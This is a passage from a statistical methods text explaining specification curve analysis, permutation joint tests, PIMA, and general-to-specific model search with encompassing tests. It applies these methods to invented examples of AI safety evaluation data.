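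1. Summarize the observed curve with a single number, such as its median estimate.
2. Shuffle the hurricanes' names at random. The storms keep their deaths, damage and dates, but any link between name and deaths is now accidental.
3. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and calculate the same summary.
4. Repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets whose summary is at least as extreme as the observed one.

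As in White's test for forecasting models, using the same shuffled data for every specification preserves the correlations between them.

The published version, *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020), uses three summaries. The first is the median estimate. The second is the share of specifications that are significant in the predicted direction. The third combines the p-values of all K specifications by converting each into a z value and calculating

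Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / √K

This is Stouffer's method. If the specifications were independent, Z would follow a standard normal distribution when there is no effect. But the specifications are correlated, which makes Z vary much more widely, so the analyst has to compare it with the resampled values instead of a normal table.

The 2015 version used the share of estimates with the predicted sign instead of Z. It also tested two findings, with 90 specifications each, from an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious résumés under randomly assigned names.

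| Finding | Median estimate | Significant in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names cause more deaths | 1.6 deaths (p = 0.46) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.85) |
| Distinctively Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 pp (p < 0.002) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Better résumés help applicants with Black names less | 2.0 pp (p = 0.03) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.16) |

Of the 500 shuffled hurricane datasets, 425 had at least 37 significant results, so the observed 37 are no evidence of an effect. The third finding passes one test and fails the other, so choosing the summary after seeing the results adds another forking path. Analysts should name the summary in advance.

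Shuffling suits experiments with random assignment. In other data it would also break the link between the variable of interest and the control variables. specr's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a tutorial for a package in the statistical language R, describes the alternative. For each specification k, the program subtracts the estimated effect from the outcome:

y*_k = y_k − b_k x_k

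Here x_k is the variable of interest and b_k is its estimated coefficient, so the effect of x_k on y*_k is exactly zero. The program then draws rows at random with replacement, refits every specification on those same rows, and repeats. In the tutorial's example with 24 specifications, 95% of the curves generated this way had between 0 and 10 significant positive results. Even 10 such results out of 24 would therefore be weak evidence of an effect.

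This subtraction works only for linear models. Safety evaluations usually have yes-or-no labels, which analysts often analyze with logistic regression, a model of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2024), in *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)*, point out that the log-odds are minus infinity for a label of 0 and plus infinity for a label of 1. Subtracting a finite effect changes neither, so the "null" data still contain the effect. The specr program does not run the test on logistic models.

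### Claims about single specifications

If the joint test rejects the null hypothesis, the analyst may conclude that the effect is real in at least one specification, but the test does not identify which. Picking out the specifications with significant results afterwards would bring back the selection problem the joint test was meant to solve.

PIMA, the method of Girardi and colleagues, allows this choice. Each observation adds a positive or negative amount, called a score, to a specification's test statistic. If the effect is zero, these scores average out to about zero. The program flips their signs at random, applies the same flips in every specification, and recalculates each standardized statistic T. After B rounds (the first is the unflipped data), a simple version of the adjusted p-value for specification k is

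p_k = (number of rounds in which the largest |T| across all specifications is at least the observed |T_k|) / B

PIMA again uses the maximum statistic. An analyst can look at all the results, choose a favourite specification, and report its adjusted p-value while keeping the family-wise error rate at 5%. PIMA also gives a lower bound on the share of specifications with a real effect, which can support a claim such as "at least a third of these specifications show an effect" even if no single specification is significant after adjustment.

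These guarantees hold only if the analyst fixes the list of specifications before running them and each specification properly accounts for confounding. In one simulation, Girardi and colleagues left two confounders out of every model. The false-positive rate rose above 30% for each specification, and the combined test did no better.

An example from Girardi and colleagues shows why a significant adjusted p-value is not enough to claim an effect. They asked whether Italians' willingness to accept a COVID-19 vaccine changed around the 2020 lockdown, using 81 specifications for each comparison of periods. All 81 showed a difference between the periods before and after the lockdown. Between the lockdown and the period after it, 29 had significant adjusted p-values. Girardi and colleagues looked at what those 29 had in common and found that 27 entered age without any transformation. They concluded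 that a poor model of age had probably produced these results, and did not claim a change between those two periods.

PIMA assumes independent observations. Safety evaluations often break this assumption, because several models answer the same prompt or one model answers it several times. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) extends the method to such data by summarizing each cluster of related observations and flipping the sign of the whole cluster. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, 20 to 40 clusters, 100 specifications and no true effect, standard mixed-effects models produced too many false positives even after Holm's correction, while PIMAX kept the rate at 5%, within simulation error. Each prompt in a safety evaluation could be treated as a cluster, but this would be a new use of the method, which the paper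 illustrates with survey data on disability.

### A grid for models A and B

Suppose the judge grades each harmful response from A and B as mild or severe. The evaluator can count both grades as harmful or only the severe grade. With three ways to treat parse failures and a choice between paired and unpaired tests, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications.

For the paired test, suppose the prompt-level records show that both models gave harmful responses to 24 prompts, of which 12 were mild from both and 12 severe from both. On another 52 prompts, one model's response was safe and the other's was not:

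| The response that was not safe | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | 18 | 10 |
| Mild harm | 6 | 2 |
| Unreadable | 12 | 4 |

These counts match the earlier totals of 60 and 40. The results, in order of size, form a small specification curve:

| Counted as harmful | Parse failures | Difference | p, unpaired | p, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and severe | Counted as harmful | 5.0 pp | 0.03 | 0.006 |
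| Severe only | Counted as harmful | 4.0 pp | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Mild and severe | Dropped | 3.3 pp (paired: 3.1) | 0.14 | 0.046 |
| Mild and severe | Counted as safe | 3.0 pp | 0.17 | 0.046 |
| Severe only | Dropped | 2.2 pp (paired: 2.1) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Severe only | Counted as safe | 2.0 pp | 0.25 | 0.13 |

B looks better in all 12 specifications, and the difference is significant in six. All four specifications that count parse failures as harmful are significant, compared with two of the other eight. The count of six depends on using a normal approximation for the paired p-values, since an exact calculation raises the two values of 0.046 to 0.065.

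For the joint test, the evaluator can swap the two models' responses at random, prompt by prompt, and recalculate all 12 specifications each time. If A and B behaved identically, the swaps would make no systematic difference. The median estimate of 3.1 pp has a joint p-value of about 0.03, and six significant results in one direction have a p-value of about 0.02. The combined Z of 6.2 would have a p-value below one in a billion if the 12 tests were independent. Its p-value under the swaps is much larger, about 0.03, because the 12 specifications largely repeat one another.

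Swapping the responses to a prompt flips the sign of that prompt's contribution to the difference, so the same swaps also give adjusted p-values in the manner of PIMA. For the six paired specifications, with a stepwise refinement like Holm's, they are:

| Counted as harmful | Parse failures counted as harmful | Parse failures dropped or counted as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Mild and severe | 0.01 | 0.08 |
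| Severe only | 0.03 | 0.18 |

A reader can conclude that A and B probably differ, and that B gives fewer responses that are either harmful or unreadable. The second conclusion holds whether or not mild harm counts. The data do not establish that B produces less harmful content, but they do not show that the models are equal in that respect either, since every estimate favours B.

### Which alternatives belong in the set

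All these methods assume that the specifications are alternative ways of answering one question, with no good reason to prefer any of them. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that analysts rarely check this, and they sort decisions into three types:

- In a Type E decision, theory or evidence indicates that the options are equivalent. Only these decisions should generate the specifications of a single multiverse.
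- In a Type N decision, the options are known to differ, and some are better justified for the question at hand.
- In a Type U decision, the analyst cannot tell. The options may well differ, but nobody knows which is right, so the analyst should explore them separately.

Two options are not equivalent if one measures the concept better, if they estimate different effects, or if one gives more precise estimates. A few poor options can make most specifications flawed. If five yes-or-no decisions each have one right answer, only 1 of the 32 possible specifications (3%) combines all five right answers.

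Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated a study of inflammation and depression in 300 people, with a true direct effect of 0.20. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers into 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01. Only 27% of the estimates were significant, and some of those were positive and others negative. An analyst who trusted the median would have wrongly concluded that inflammation has no effect on depression.

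Controlling for fatigue caused much of the distortion. In the simulated world, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue. Among people who are equally tired, those with less inflammation tend to be more depressed, since something else must account for their fatigue. Controlling for fatigue therefore creates a negative link that cancels the true positive one, and half of the specifications controlled for it. After checking each decision, Del Giudice and Gangestad kept two separate sets of six specifications, one that controlled for fatigue and one that did not, because a real researcher might not know what causes what.

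A similar problem may have affected a prominent real result. An influential study used a specification curve and found no relevant association between technology use and teenagers' mental well-being. Semken and Rossell (2022) attribute this finding to wrong adjustment for control variables, which they say can also cause false positives. Del Giudice and Gangestad object to the use of more than 15,000 shortened versions of well-being questionnaires in one analysis on this topic. They estimate that a single question from one 25-item questionnaire has a reliability (the share of variation that is signal and not noise) of about 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the whole questionnaire.

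Their framework divides the grid for A and B into smaller sets. The paired test makes better use of the data, so choosing between the two tests is a Type N decision, and the unpaired half of the grid should be removed. Counting parse failures as harmful and dropping them answer different questions, as intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses do in clinical trials, so they belong in separate sets. Dropping parse failures and counting them as safe are close to equivalent here. The threshold for harm could be a Type U decision, unless the evaluator can specify which level of severity the safety claim concerns.

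The median gap of 3.1 pp and the joint p-values therefore have no clear interpretation, because they mix the two. The adjusted p-values are less affected, since each belongs to a specification with a definite meaning.

### Replies to the objection

Steegen et al. anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that options need not be interchangeable and that readers can argue for some over others when interpreting the grid. They still wanted analysts to include every plausible option, not only the most plausible ones. They agreed that if one option is clearly right, variation across the others is uninformative.

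Simonsohn and colleagues accept that only an expert can decide which specifications are reasonable, and that experts will disagree. They think the curve helps show why. If two researchers reach different conclusions because they accept different sets of specifications, they need better theory. If they accept nearly the same set but have reported different specifications from it, publishing the whole curve resolves the disagreement.

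A more practical reply is that researchers often don't know enough to sort their decisions. Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, that analysis choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale. If so, many decisions will be Type U. Analysts who kept only the options with a proven justification would have very few left, or would be tempted to invent justifications for the options they like.

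The main weakness of a strict filter is that evaluators may be tempted to exclude inconvenient specifications by calling them "not equivalent". Del Giudice and Gangestad answer that analysts must publish their reasons for each classification, which others can then dispute. This is a fair answer if the evaluator classifies the decisions before seeing the results and also releases the excluded specifications, so that readers who disagree can put them back.

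The objection is strongest against joint tests and averages. Specr's developers long declined to add a joint test to their package for this reason, and they repeated the warning when they added one after frequent requests. A plot that separates the results by analysis choice is less vulnerable. In the inflammation study, such a plot showed that the estimates were mostly negative with fatigue as a control and mostly positive without it, which would prompt a careful analyst to ask why.

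In 2026, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people reason about data, asked the more basic question of what a multiverse is good for. The examples above suggest that it is best at finding the choices a result depends on. It can also discourage selective reporting if the analyst lists the options honestly. It is much less suited to producing one best estimate, because the median depends on which options the analyst includes. For example, adding a second, nearly identical version of "dropped" to the grid for A and B would pull the median towards that treatment without adding information.

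### Use in machine learning

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024), an early application to machine learning, examined the fairness of systems that predict whether people have public health insurance. The researchers listed decisions about how to build and evaluate such a system, ran the combinations, and calculated measures of fairness and performance for each. The same trained model could receive very different fairness scores depending only on how they evaluated it. A developer could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing a convenient evaluation. Simson and colleagues call this fairness hacking.

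The design separates training choices from evaluation choices, both of which safety evaluators also face. Training choices change the model itself, so different scores may reflect real differences in behaviour. When only the evaluation changes, any difference in scores comes from the measurement, so only evaluation choices are relevant to whether a claim about an existing model survives other reasonable analyses.

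Later work has moved closer to safety. Baumann and colleagues' grid of language models and prompts was a multiverse of labelling choices, although they used it to measure error rates rather than to test one finding. Gringras drew specification curves for the effects of scaffolds on safety scores. Other researchers have begun using AI agents to generate the specifications.

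## Automated multi-path search and encompassing tests

A multiverse analysis keeps every reasonable specification and leaves readers to interpret the spread of results. Econometricians in the *general-to-specific* tradition try to narrow the specifications to one or a few models and explain why the others gave different results. They start with a regression that contains every candidate variable, check that it describes the data adequately, remove unnecessary variables, and test the resulting model against competing ones. No published safety evaluation appears to have used these methods, so the invented examples below are an extrapolation from economics.

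### Starting from the general model

The approach goes back to the econometrician Denis Sargan and the London School of Economics in the 1960s, according to Pretis, Reade and Sucarrat (2018), in *Automated General-to-Specific (GETS) Regression Modeling and Indicator Saturation for Outliers*. The starting regression is the *general unrestricted model*:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_k x_k + u

Here y is the outcome, the x's are the candidate variables and u is the error. A candidate is relevant if its true coefficient is not zero. Analysts assume only that some version of this equation, with the right variables kept, is a statistically valid description of the data. It does not have to contain everything that produced the data, which would be impossible for an economy.

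An analyst who starts with a small model and adds variables as needed tests each addition in a model that may still lack something important. Suppose long prompts draw more harmful responses, technical prompts draw fewer, and technical prompts tend to be long. Tested alone, each variable may seem to have no effect because the other cancels it, and the analyst could stop before finding either. *A Tale of 3 Cities* (Castle and Hendry, 2011) describes this as a general weakness of searches that expand a model, since they can miss key combinations of variables.

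Before removing any variables, the analyst runs specification tests on the general model. These look for signs that the regression's assumptions fail, such as residuals that are correlated with each other, have an uneven spread or are far from normal. A model that passes is *congruent* with the data. The tests come first because every later deletion relies on t statistics, which are unreliable if the assumptions fail. As Hendry and Krolzig point out, an information criterion such as BIC does not include this check, so it will pick the best of a set of models even if all of them are poor.

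### The PcGets algorithm

Hendry and Krolzig automated this process in a program called PcGets. It has fourteen steps, which fall into four stages:

1. **Set-up.** The analyst writes down the general model, using theory and earlier evidence, and if possible chooses candidates that are not strongly correlated. The analyst also picks the specification tests and the significance levels. Two preset strategies are available, Liberal (aimed at about 5%) and Conservative (about 1%). The program then estimates the model and checks that it passes the tests, if necessary after adjusting for outliers.
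2. **Pre-search.** The program tests groups of variables at a loose significance level, removes those that clearly contribute nothing, and estimates the smaller model that remains.
3. **Multi-path search.** Each variable that could be deleted first starts a separate path. Along each path, the program keeps deleting insignificant variables and repeats the specification tests after each deletion. A path ends at a *terminal model*, when every remaining variable is significant or any further deletion would fail a specification test. The program then tests the terminal models against their *union*, the model that contains every variable found in any of them, and discards those that have lost significant information. The union of the survivors becomes the new starting model, and the search repeats until one model is left or several that the tests cannot separate. If several are left, the program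 reports them all and chooses one by a fixed criterion.
4. **Sub-sample check.** The program tests every variable in the final model again in two overlapping parts of the sample. A variable that is significant in the full sample but not in the parts is less reliable.

Pre-search can delete a relevant variable when it is tested in a group with irrelevant ones. If one variable out of ten matters, then by Hendry and Krolzig's approximation, a 5% test of the whole group will be significant only if that variable's t statistic reaches about 3.2. Their preliminary check at twice the strict level, which tests only the largest t statistic in the group, needs about 2.6. Wrongly deleting a variable at this stage is worse than wrongly keeping one, because later stages can still remove a variable that was kept by mistake.

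The program needs to follow many paths because candidate variables are usually correlated. Suppose a scaffold pads every prompt with instructions, so that scaffold use and prompt length have a correlation of 0.9. In a model with both, their t statistics are 1.2 and 1.3, so neither is significant. If the analyst deletes one, the other's t statistic rises above 5 because it now also picks up the deleted variable's effect. A program that follows a single path would delete the scaffold, whose t statistic is slightly smaller, and report a strong effect of length. With a slightly different set of prompts, it could have deleted length and reported a strong effect of the scaffold.

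PcGets would follow both paths to two terminal models, find that each passes the test against their union, and report both. The analyst would learn that the data cannot separate the two explanations. Hendry and Krolzig see almost no hope of determining which variables matter when the correlation is as high as 0.99. They suggest that users check how many terminal models the search produced and use subject knowledge to choose between them.

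Simulations judge such a search by two averages. Suppose there are N candidates, of which the first n are relevant, and variable j survives the search in a share p_j of the simulated datasets. *Potency* is the average share of relevant candidates that the search keeps, and *gauge* is the average share of irrelevant candidates that it wrongly keeps:

potency = (p₁ + … + p_n) / n

gauge = (p_{n+1} + … + p_N) / (N − n)

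Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020), in *Robust Discovery of Regression Models*, want gauge to be close to the chosen significance level α and potency to be close to what the same tests would achieve if the analyst had started from the true model. Gauge is not quite the same as a false-positive rate for t-tests, because the search sometimes keeps an insignificant variable whose deletion would make the model fail a specification test.

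### Autometrics and the R package gets

PcGets can reach the same model several times, since deleting length and then language leads to the same model as deleting them in the reverse order. Its successor, Autometrics, which Jurgen Doornik published in 2009, replaces the separate paths with a tree. The general model is the root, each branch removes one more variable, and each model appears only once. If a deletion fails its test, the program can skip all the smaller models further along that branch. Hué, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation in high-dimensional linear regression*, describe Autometrics' main setting as the target size α, roughly the share of irrelevant variables the user is willing to keep.

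Autometrics also works when there are more candidate variables than observations, which ordinary regression cannot handle. It splits the candidates into blocks, selects from each block, and reduces the merged selections to a smaller model. It then searches the remaining candidates while keeping that model fixed, and alternates between expanding and reducing until it finds nothing new. With 200 observations, a block holds 40 variables by default. Analysts create such large candidate sets when they add an indicator for every observation to find outliers. In an evaluation, these indicators might flag individual prompts whose results the statistical model cannot explain.

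An analyst can force the program to keep certain variables regardless of their significance. For A and B, the obvious choice is the term for which model answered, because the comparison needs that estimate even if it is close to zero. Hué and colleagues warn that a forced variable's estimate can still be biased, because Autometrics may discard a control variable that has a weak effect but is strongly correlated with the forced variable. The forced variable's coefficient then absorbs the control's effect. They recommend running the selection twice, once for variables that predict the outcome and once for variables that predict the forced variable, and keeping everything that either run selects. The problem does not arise for A and B, because they answered the same prompts, but it would with logs of real use, where people bring different requests to each model.

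The free R package `gets` follows a simpler version of the procedure. As Pretis and colleagues describe it, each insignificant variable in the general model starts a path. After every deletion, the program repeats the specification tests and tests the smaller model against the general one. It then picks the terminal model with the best score on an information criterion, without searching again from the union of the terminal models. On a 1.8 GHz processor with 200 observations, a search took 0.8 seconds for 10 irrelevant candidate variables, 15 seconds for 40 and 114 seconds for 80. That is slow compared with other selection methods, but negligible next to the time needed to collect and score model responses.

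Many economists have distrusted automated selection. Castle and Hendry list the main complaints: it overfits, repeated testing invalidates the inferences, the answer depends on the path searched, and it amounts to measurement without theory. They reply that the program explores all feasible paths, that the analyst can force theoretically important variables to stay, and that the significance level controls the number of chance finds (the αn rule). They also separate errors due to search from errors due to inference. Even an analyst who started with exactly the right variables would lose some by chance when testing their significance, so they attribute only the additional losses to the search. This is a fair way to judge an algorithm, but both kinds of error matter to a reader deciding whether to trust a safety claim.

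### What encompassing means

A model M₁ *encompasses* a rival M₂ if M₁ can account for M₂'s results. *The Encompassing Principle and its Application to Testing Non-Nested Hypotheses* (Mizon and Richard, 1986) builds a testing framework on this idea. The analyst works out what results M₂ should give if M₁ were true, and compares them with M₂'s actual results.

*Encompassing in Stationary Linear Dynamic Models* (Govaerts, Hendry and Richard, 1994) discusses a simple case. Suppose that in model M₁, each year's value is 0.8 times the previous year's value plus noise, while model M₂ relates each value to the one two years earlier. If M₁ is right, estimating M₂ should give a coefficient of about 0.8², or 0.64. Getting that result is no evidence against M₁, but getting 0.9 would mean that M₁ is missing something. If instead only the value from two years earlier mattered, as in M₂, a regression on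 the previous year's value should give a coefficient of zero, so a finding of 0.8 would count heavily against M₂.

To turn this into a test, let φ̂ be a number estimated in M₂, such as a coefficient, and let φ(α̂) be the value that M₁ implies for it, given M₁'s own estimates α̂. The *encompassing difference* is

Δ = φ̂ − φ(α̂)

If Δ is large compared with its standard error, M₁ does not encompass M₂.

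For linear regressions without time lags there is a shortcut. Let M₁ use the variables X, M₂ the variables Z, and the union model both. M₁ *parsimoniously encompasses* the union if it is a special case of the union that loses nothing significant. Govaerts and colleagues report that, in such regressions, M₁ encompasses M₂ exactly when it parsimoniously encompasses the union. The analyst can therefore use the ordinary F-test for deleting variables:

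F = [(RSS₁ − RSS_u) / q] / [RSS_u / (n − k)]

RSS₁ and RSS_u are the residual sums of squares of M₁ and the union, q is the number of coefficients that M₁ leaves out, n is the number of observations, and k is the number of parameters in the union. A large F means that M₁ fits significantly worse than the union, so Z contains information that M₁ lacks. PcGets applies this test to each terminal model.

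Ericsson notes in *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis*, citing a proof by Gouriéroux and Monfort, that a larger model does not always account for the findings of a smaller model nested within it. A congruent general model, meaning one that describes the data well, will encompass its own simplifications, but one that describes the data badly may not. This is another reason to begin with specification tests.

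M₁ and M₂ are *non-nested* if neither is a special case of the other. The F-test handles such pairs by building a union that contains both. Other tests compare the two models directly, either through their likelihoods, as Cox's test does, or by adding M₂'s fitted values to M₁ as a single extra variable, which is also common. In *The Encompassing Principle and Hypothesis Testing*, Lu and Mizon (1996) interpret Cox's test, too, as a test of parsimonious encompassing.

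These direct tests compare a single number, while the F-test checks all q coefficients. That can make them more powerful when M₂ has many extra variables, but a single number can also match by accident. Mizon and Richard showed that some tests also accept cases outside the hypothesis they are supposed to test, so they can keep accepting a false model however much data the analyst collects. They describe the F-test as a "complete" test of parametric encompassing. Bontemps and Mizon (2008), in *Encompassing*, observe that the literature contains several notions of encompassing, so an analyst who reports that one model encompasses another should name the test.

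A better fit is not enough. Unless the two regressions are identical, a model that encompasses its rival must also fit better, but a model can fit better without encompassing the rival, as *Encompassing Tests for Nonparametric Regressions* (2022) explains. The analyst should therefore run the test in both directions:

| M₁ against the union | M₂ against the union | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | M₁ encompasses M₂ |
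| Fails | Passes | M₂ encompasses M₁ |
| Passes | Passes | The data do not separate the models |
| Fails | Fails | Each model lacks something that the other has |

### A worked example: scaffold or answer format?

Suppose models A and B answer questions on 50 topics, both directly and inside a scaffold. A judge scores each response from 0 (harmless) to 10. Averaging the scores for each combination of model, topic and scaffold gives 2 × 50 × 2 = 200 cell means. The questions are open-ended in 80 of the 100 scaffolded cells but only 20 of the 100 direct cells, and multiple-choice in the rest.

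Two teams analyze these data. Both use an intercept and terms for the model, prompt length and prompt language, which are balanced across scaffolds and formats. One team adds a term for the scaffold and reports that scaffolding raises harm by 0.31 points (t = 4.6). The other adds a term for answer format and reports that open-ended questions raise harm by 0.41 points (t = 6.4). The union model includes both the scaffold and format terms, so it has 6 parameters.

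| Model | Residual sum of squares | Scaffold effect | Format effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold model | 44.0 | 0.31 | not included |
| Format model | 40.3 | not included | 0.41 |
| Union | 40.0 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Dropping answer format from the union gives the scaffold model:

F = (44.0 − 40.0) / (40.0 / 194) ≈ 19.4

Dropping the scaffold term gives the format model:

F = (40.3 − 40.0) / (40.0 / 194) ≈ 1.5

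An F statistic above about 3.9 is significant at the 5% level here. The scaffold model fails the encompassing test (p < 0.0001) and the format model passes (p = 0.23). The format model therefore accounts for the scaffold model's finding, but not vice versa.

Open-ended questions make up 80% of the scaffolded cells and 20% of the direct ones, a difference of 60 percentage points. If only format mattered, the scaffold team should have found an effect of 0.60 × 0.41, or about 0.25 points. They found 0.31, an encompassing difference of 1.2 standard errors. If only the scaffold mattered, the format team should have found 0.60 × 0.31, or about 0.19 points. They found 0.41, a difference of 4.4 standard errors. Squaring 1.2 and 4.4 gives the two F statistics, apart from rounding. Because each rival model adds only one variable, the test that uses fitted values would give the same answers.

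A model can fit better than its rival without encompassing it. If dropping the scaffold term had raised the residual sum of squares to 42.0 instead of 40.3, the format model would still fit better than the scaffold model, whose residual sum of squares is 44.0. But the F statistic for dropping the scaffold term would be 9.7 (p = 0.002), so describing the data would require both effects.

An automated search that started from the union model would remove the scaffold term, whose t statistic in that model is 1.2, and stop at the format model. It would never reach the scaffold model, because it is not allowed to delete the format term. The test in the other direction is useful because another team has published the scaffold model, and its readers want to know why the two teams disagree.

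The result does not show that scaffolding is harmless. The 95% confidence interval for the scaffold effect in the union runs from about −0.06 to 0.26 points, so an evaluator who considers 0.2 points important cannot rule out an effect of that size. A small sample makes any difference harder to detect, which also makes it easier for a model to pass an encompassing test.

The test also cannot establish causation. If the scaffold itself rewrites multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, a developer who deploys it will still see harm rise by about 0.31 points, mostly through the change of format. The scaffold model would then correctly estimate the total increase, and the format model would describe how it happens.

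Evaluators can run the experiment again, which economists usually cannot do. If they tested every topic in both formats, with and without the scaffold, format and scaffold would no longer be correlated. With the same number of cells and the same residual variance, the standard error of the scaffold effect would fall from 0.080 to 0.064.

### When should a changing estimate worry us?

Ericsson uses encompassing to criticize *extreme bounds analysis*, economist Edward Leamer's precursor to the specification curve. This method calculates the range of estimates for one coefficient as the analyst adds and removes optional control variables. The finding counts as robust if the range excludes zero and fragile otherwise. Ericsson argues that the range means little until the analyst knows why the estimates vary.

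In one of his examples, the variable of interest has a true effect of 1, a control variable has an effect of −3, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. With the control included, the estimate is about 1. Without it, the estimate is about

1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5

The sign changes only because the smaller model omits a variable that belongs in the regression, and an F-test would reject that omission. With 100 observations, the full model's estimate of the effect has a standard error of about 0.12 and a t statistic above 8. The full model also correctly predicts the smaller model's result. Extreme bounds analysis still classifies the finding as fragile because the sign changes.

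Ericsson found the same pattern in an equation for UK money demand, estimated from 100 quarters of data. Removing the interest rate reversed the sign of another variable's coefficient. The interest rate had an F statistic of 109.5 in the full equation, so the model without it was not a credible alternative.

A result can also be robust but wrong if every specification omits the same confounder, as in the simulation by Girardi and colleagues. An encompassing test cannot reveal the error either if nobody listed that confounder as a candidate variable. Castle and Hendry consider a starting model with missing variables the most realistic case. They defend selection mainly by comparing it with fitting a fixed theory that omits the same variables.

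On this view, an evaluator should not give equal weight to a specification that the data clearly reject, but taking the median of a multiverse does this. Ericsson compares averaging over good and bad models to mixing a little good wine with a lot of bad.

But this argument works only if the fuller model is the right one for the question. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation of inflammation and depression, fatigue was a consequence of both. An automated search would keep fatigue in a general model for depression because it would be highly significant. The F-test would then reject the model without fatigue, which estimated the effect of inflammation correctly, in favour of the model with fatigue, which got it wrong. An encompassing test finds the model that best accounts for the outcome from the candidates it is given. The analyst has to exclude candidates that are consequences of the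 outcome before the search begins, because no test within the search will exclude them.

### What safety data require

The classic algorithm fits linear regressions, often to time series. Its usual specification tests check for correlation between successive quarters, and its pre-search removes groups of time lags. These steps have no obvious use in a safety evaluation because prompts have no natural order. The sub-sample check could still work if the evaluator split the prompts at random. Four other features of safety data cause more serious problems.

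The variance of a yes-or-no label depends on the harmful rate. It is 0.09 when the rate is 10% and 0.25 when it is 50%, so a test for constant variance will tend to fail whenever conditions differ in harmful rate. In Hendry and Krolzig's simulations, the program dropped any specification test that the general model clearly failed. Doing the same here would remove a check that could reveal a problem with the model. Averaging labels into cell means helps, but cells with different harmful rates or different numbers of prompts still differ in precision.

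Logistic regression deals with this more directly. Version 0.40 of gets, released in July 2026, can estimate logistic models and simplify them automatically, according to RDocumentation's *General-to-Specific (GETS) Modelling and Indicator Saturation Methods* (2026). A likelihood-ratio test would replace the F-test. But the shortcut that multiplied 0.60 by 0.41 is exact only for linear models. In a logistic regression, leaving out even a perfectly balanced variable changes the other coefficients. To test whether the format model explains the scaffold team's coefficient, the evaluator could repeatedly simulate labels from the fitted format model, fit the scaffold model to each simulated set, and check whether the published coefficient is typical of the results.

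The F-test assumes independent errors, but the four cells for each topic share the same questions, so an unusually provocative topic will raise all four scores. Suppose the errors within a topic have a correlation of 0.3. For a variable that differs only between topics, such as the prompt's language, the variance of the estimate is then 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times what the usual formula gives. The F statistic will be almost twice as large as it should be, and the search will keep too many such variables. The scaffold varies within each topic, so the usual formula may understate the evidence for its effect, as an unpaired test did for A and B.

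Standard errors that allow for clusters, or models with a separate random effect for each prompt, would handle this. In 2018, Pretis and colleagues listed panel data, in which the same units appear repeatedly, as a model type they hoped to add to the gets package. Version 0.40 has no ready-made search for mixed-effects models. Users can supply their own estimator and specification tests, so an evaluator could add clustered standard errors, but would need simulations to check that the search still keeps the expected share of irrelevant variables.

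A single scaffold term without interactions assumes that the scaffold affects every model in the same way on every benchmark. This assumption can be misleading: in Gringras's results, map-reduce made one model much worse on the sycophancy test and another much better. A search that started with only a pooled term might delete it as insignificant, wrongly suggesting that the scaffold has no effect.

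The general model therefore needs interaction terms, and their number rises quickly. With six models, four benchmarks and four conditions (direct use and three scaffolds), a regression with every interaction has 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 coefficients, 84 of them for interactions. If the true value of all 84 were zero, a search at the 5% level would still keep about four on average. The standard algorithm also treats each term as a separate candidate, so it could delete the main scaffold term but keep the scaffold's interaction with one model, which would change the meaning of the remaining coefficient. An evaluator would have to add a rule that keeps related terms together.

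An F-test can only compare regression models of the same outcome. Answer format and prompt length can be regressors in the union model because they describe the conditions under which the AI model responded. But the choice of judge and the rule for parse failures change the outcome itself. If two teams use different judges, their residual sums of squares measure errors in different quantities, so an F-test can't compare them.

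An evaluator can partly get around this by stacking the data, so that each response appears once for each judge, with the judge as a variable. The regression can then test whether the gap between A and B depends on the judge, provided the standard errors allow for the repeated responses. This test is useful for a different question, which is how much the judges disagree. Dropping an insignificant judge term would mean only that the judges agree closely enough to pool.

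The more cautious design is to run a separate search for each judge and each parse-failure rule, and to report the final models side by side as a small multiverse. If answer format stays in the final model under one judge but is dropped under another, no encompassing test can determine which judge measured harm correctly. The evaluator would need human labels for a sample of the responses.

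## What simulations and the growth-regression dispute show about automated search

Economists judge a search procedure by generating artificial data from a known model and counting how often the procedure recovers that model. The main experiments used economic or purely artificial data, so applying their results to safety evaluations is an extrapolation.

### Recovering a known model

Michael Lovell's 1983 study of "data mining", meaning a search through many regressions for one that looks good, set the pattern for later simulations. Lovell built known models from 20 economic series and found that simple search rules did badly at recovering those models. *Evaluating Automatic Model Selection* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2010) cites the study as evidence that choosing models by their fit does not produce useful ones.

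Hoover and Perez (1999), in *Data mining reconsidered*, reran the experiment with a program that imitated general-to-specific practice. They generated 1,000 datasets from each of nine models. Every dataset had 139 quarters and 40 candidate variables: 18 US series, the previous quarter's value of each, and four lags of the outcome. The program followed ten deletion paths, each starting with the removal of one of the ten least significant variables, and chose the best-fitting model that the paths reached. In the working-paper version, which has the same title, Hoover and Perez (1997) had concluded that this approach "clearly dominates" the methods Lovell studied.

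Becker, Paruolo and Saltelli (2018), in *Exploring Hoover and Perez's Experimental Designs Using Global Sensitivity Analysis*, repeated the work with 10,000 datasets per model. For five of the models, the program found exactly the right variables in these shares of the datasets:

| Variables in the true model | 1% level | 5% level | 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Money supply | 81.8% | 31.1% | 7.0% |
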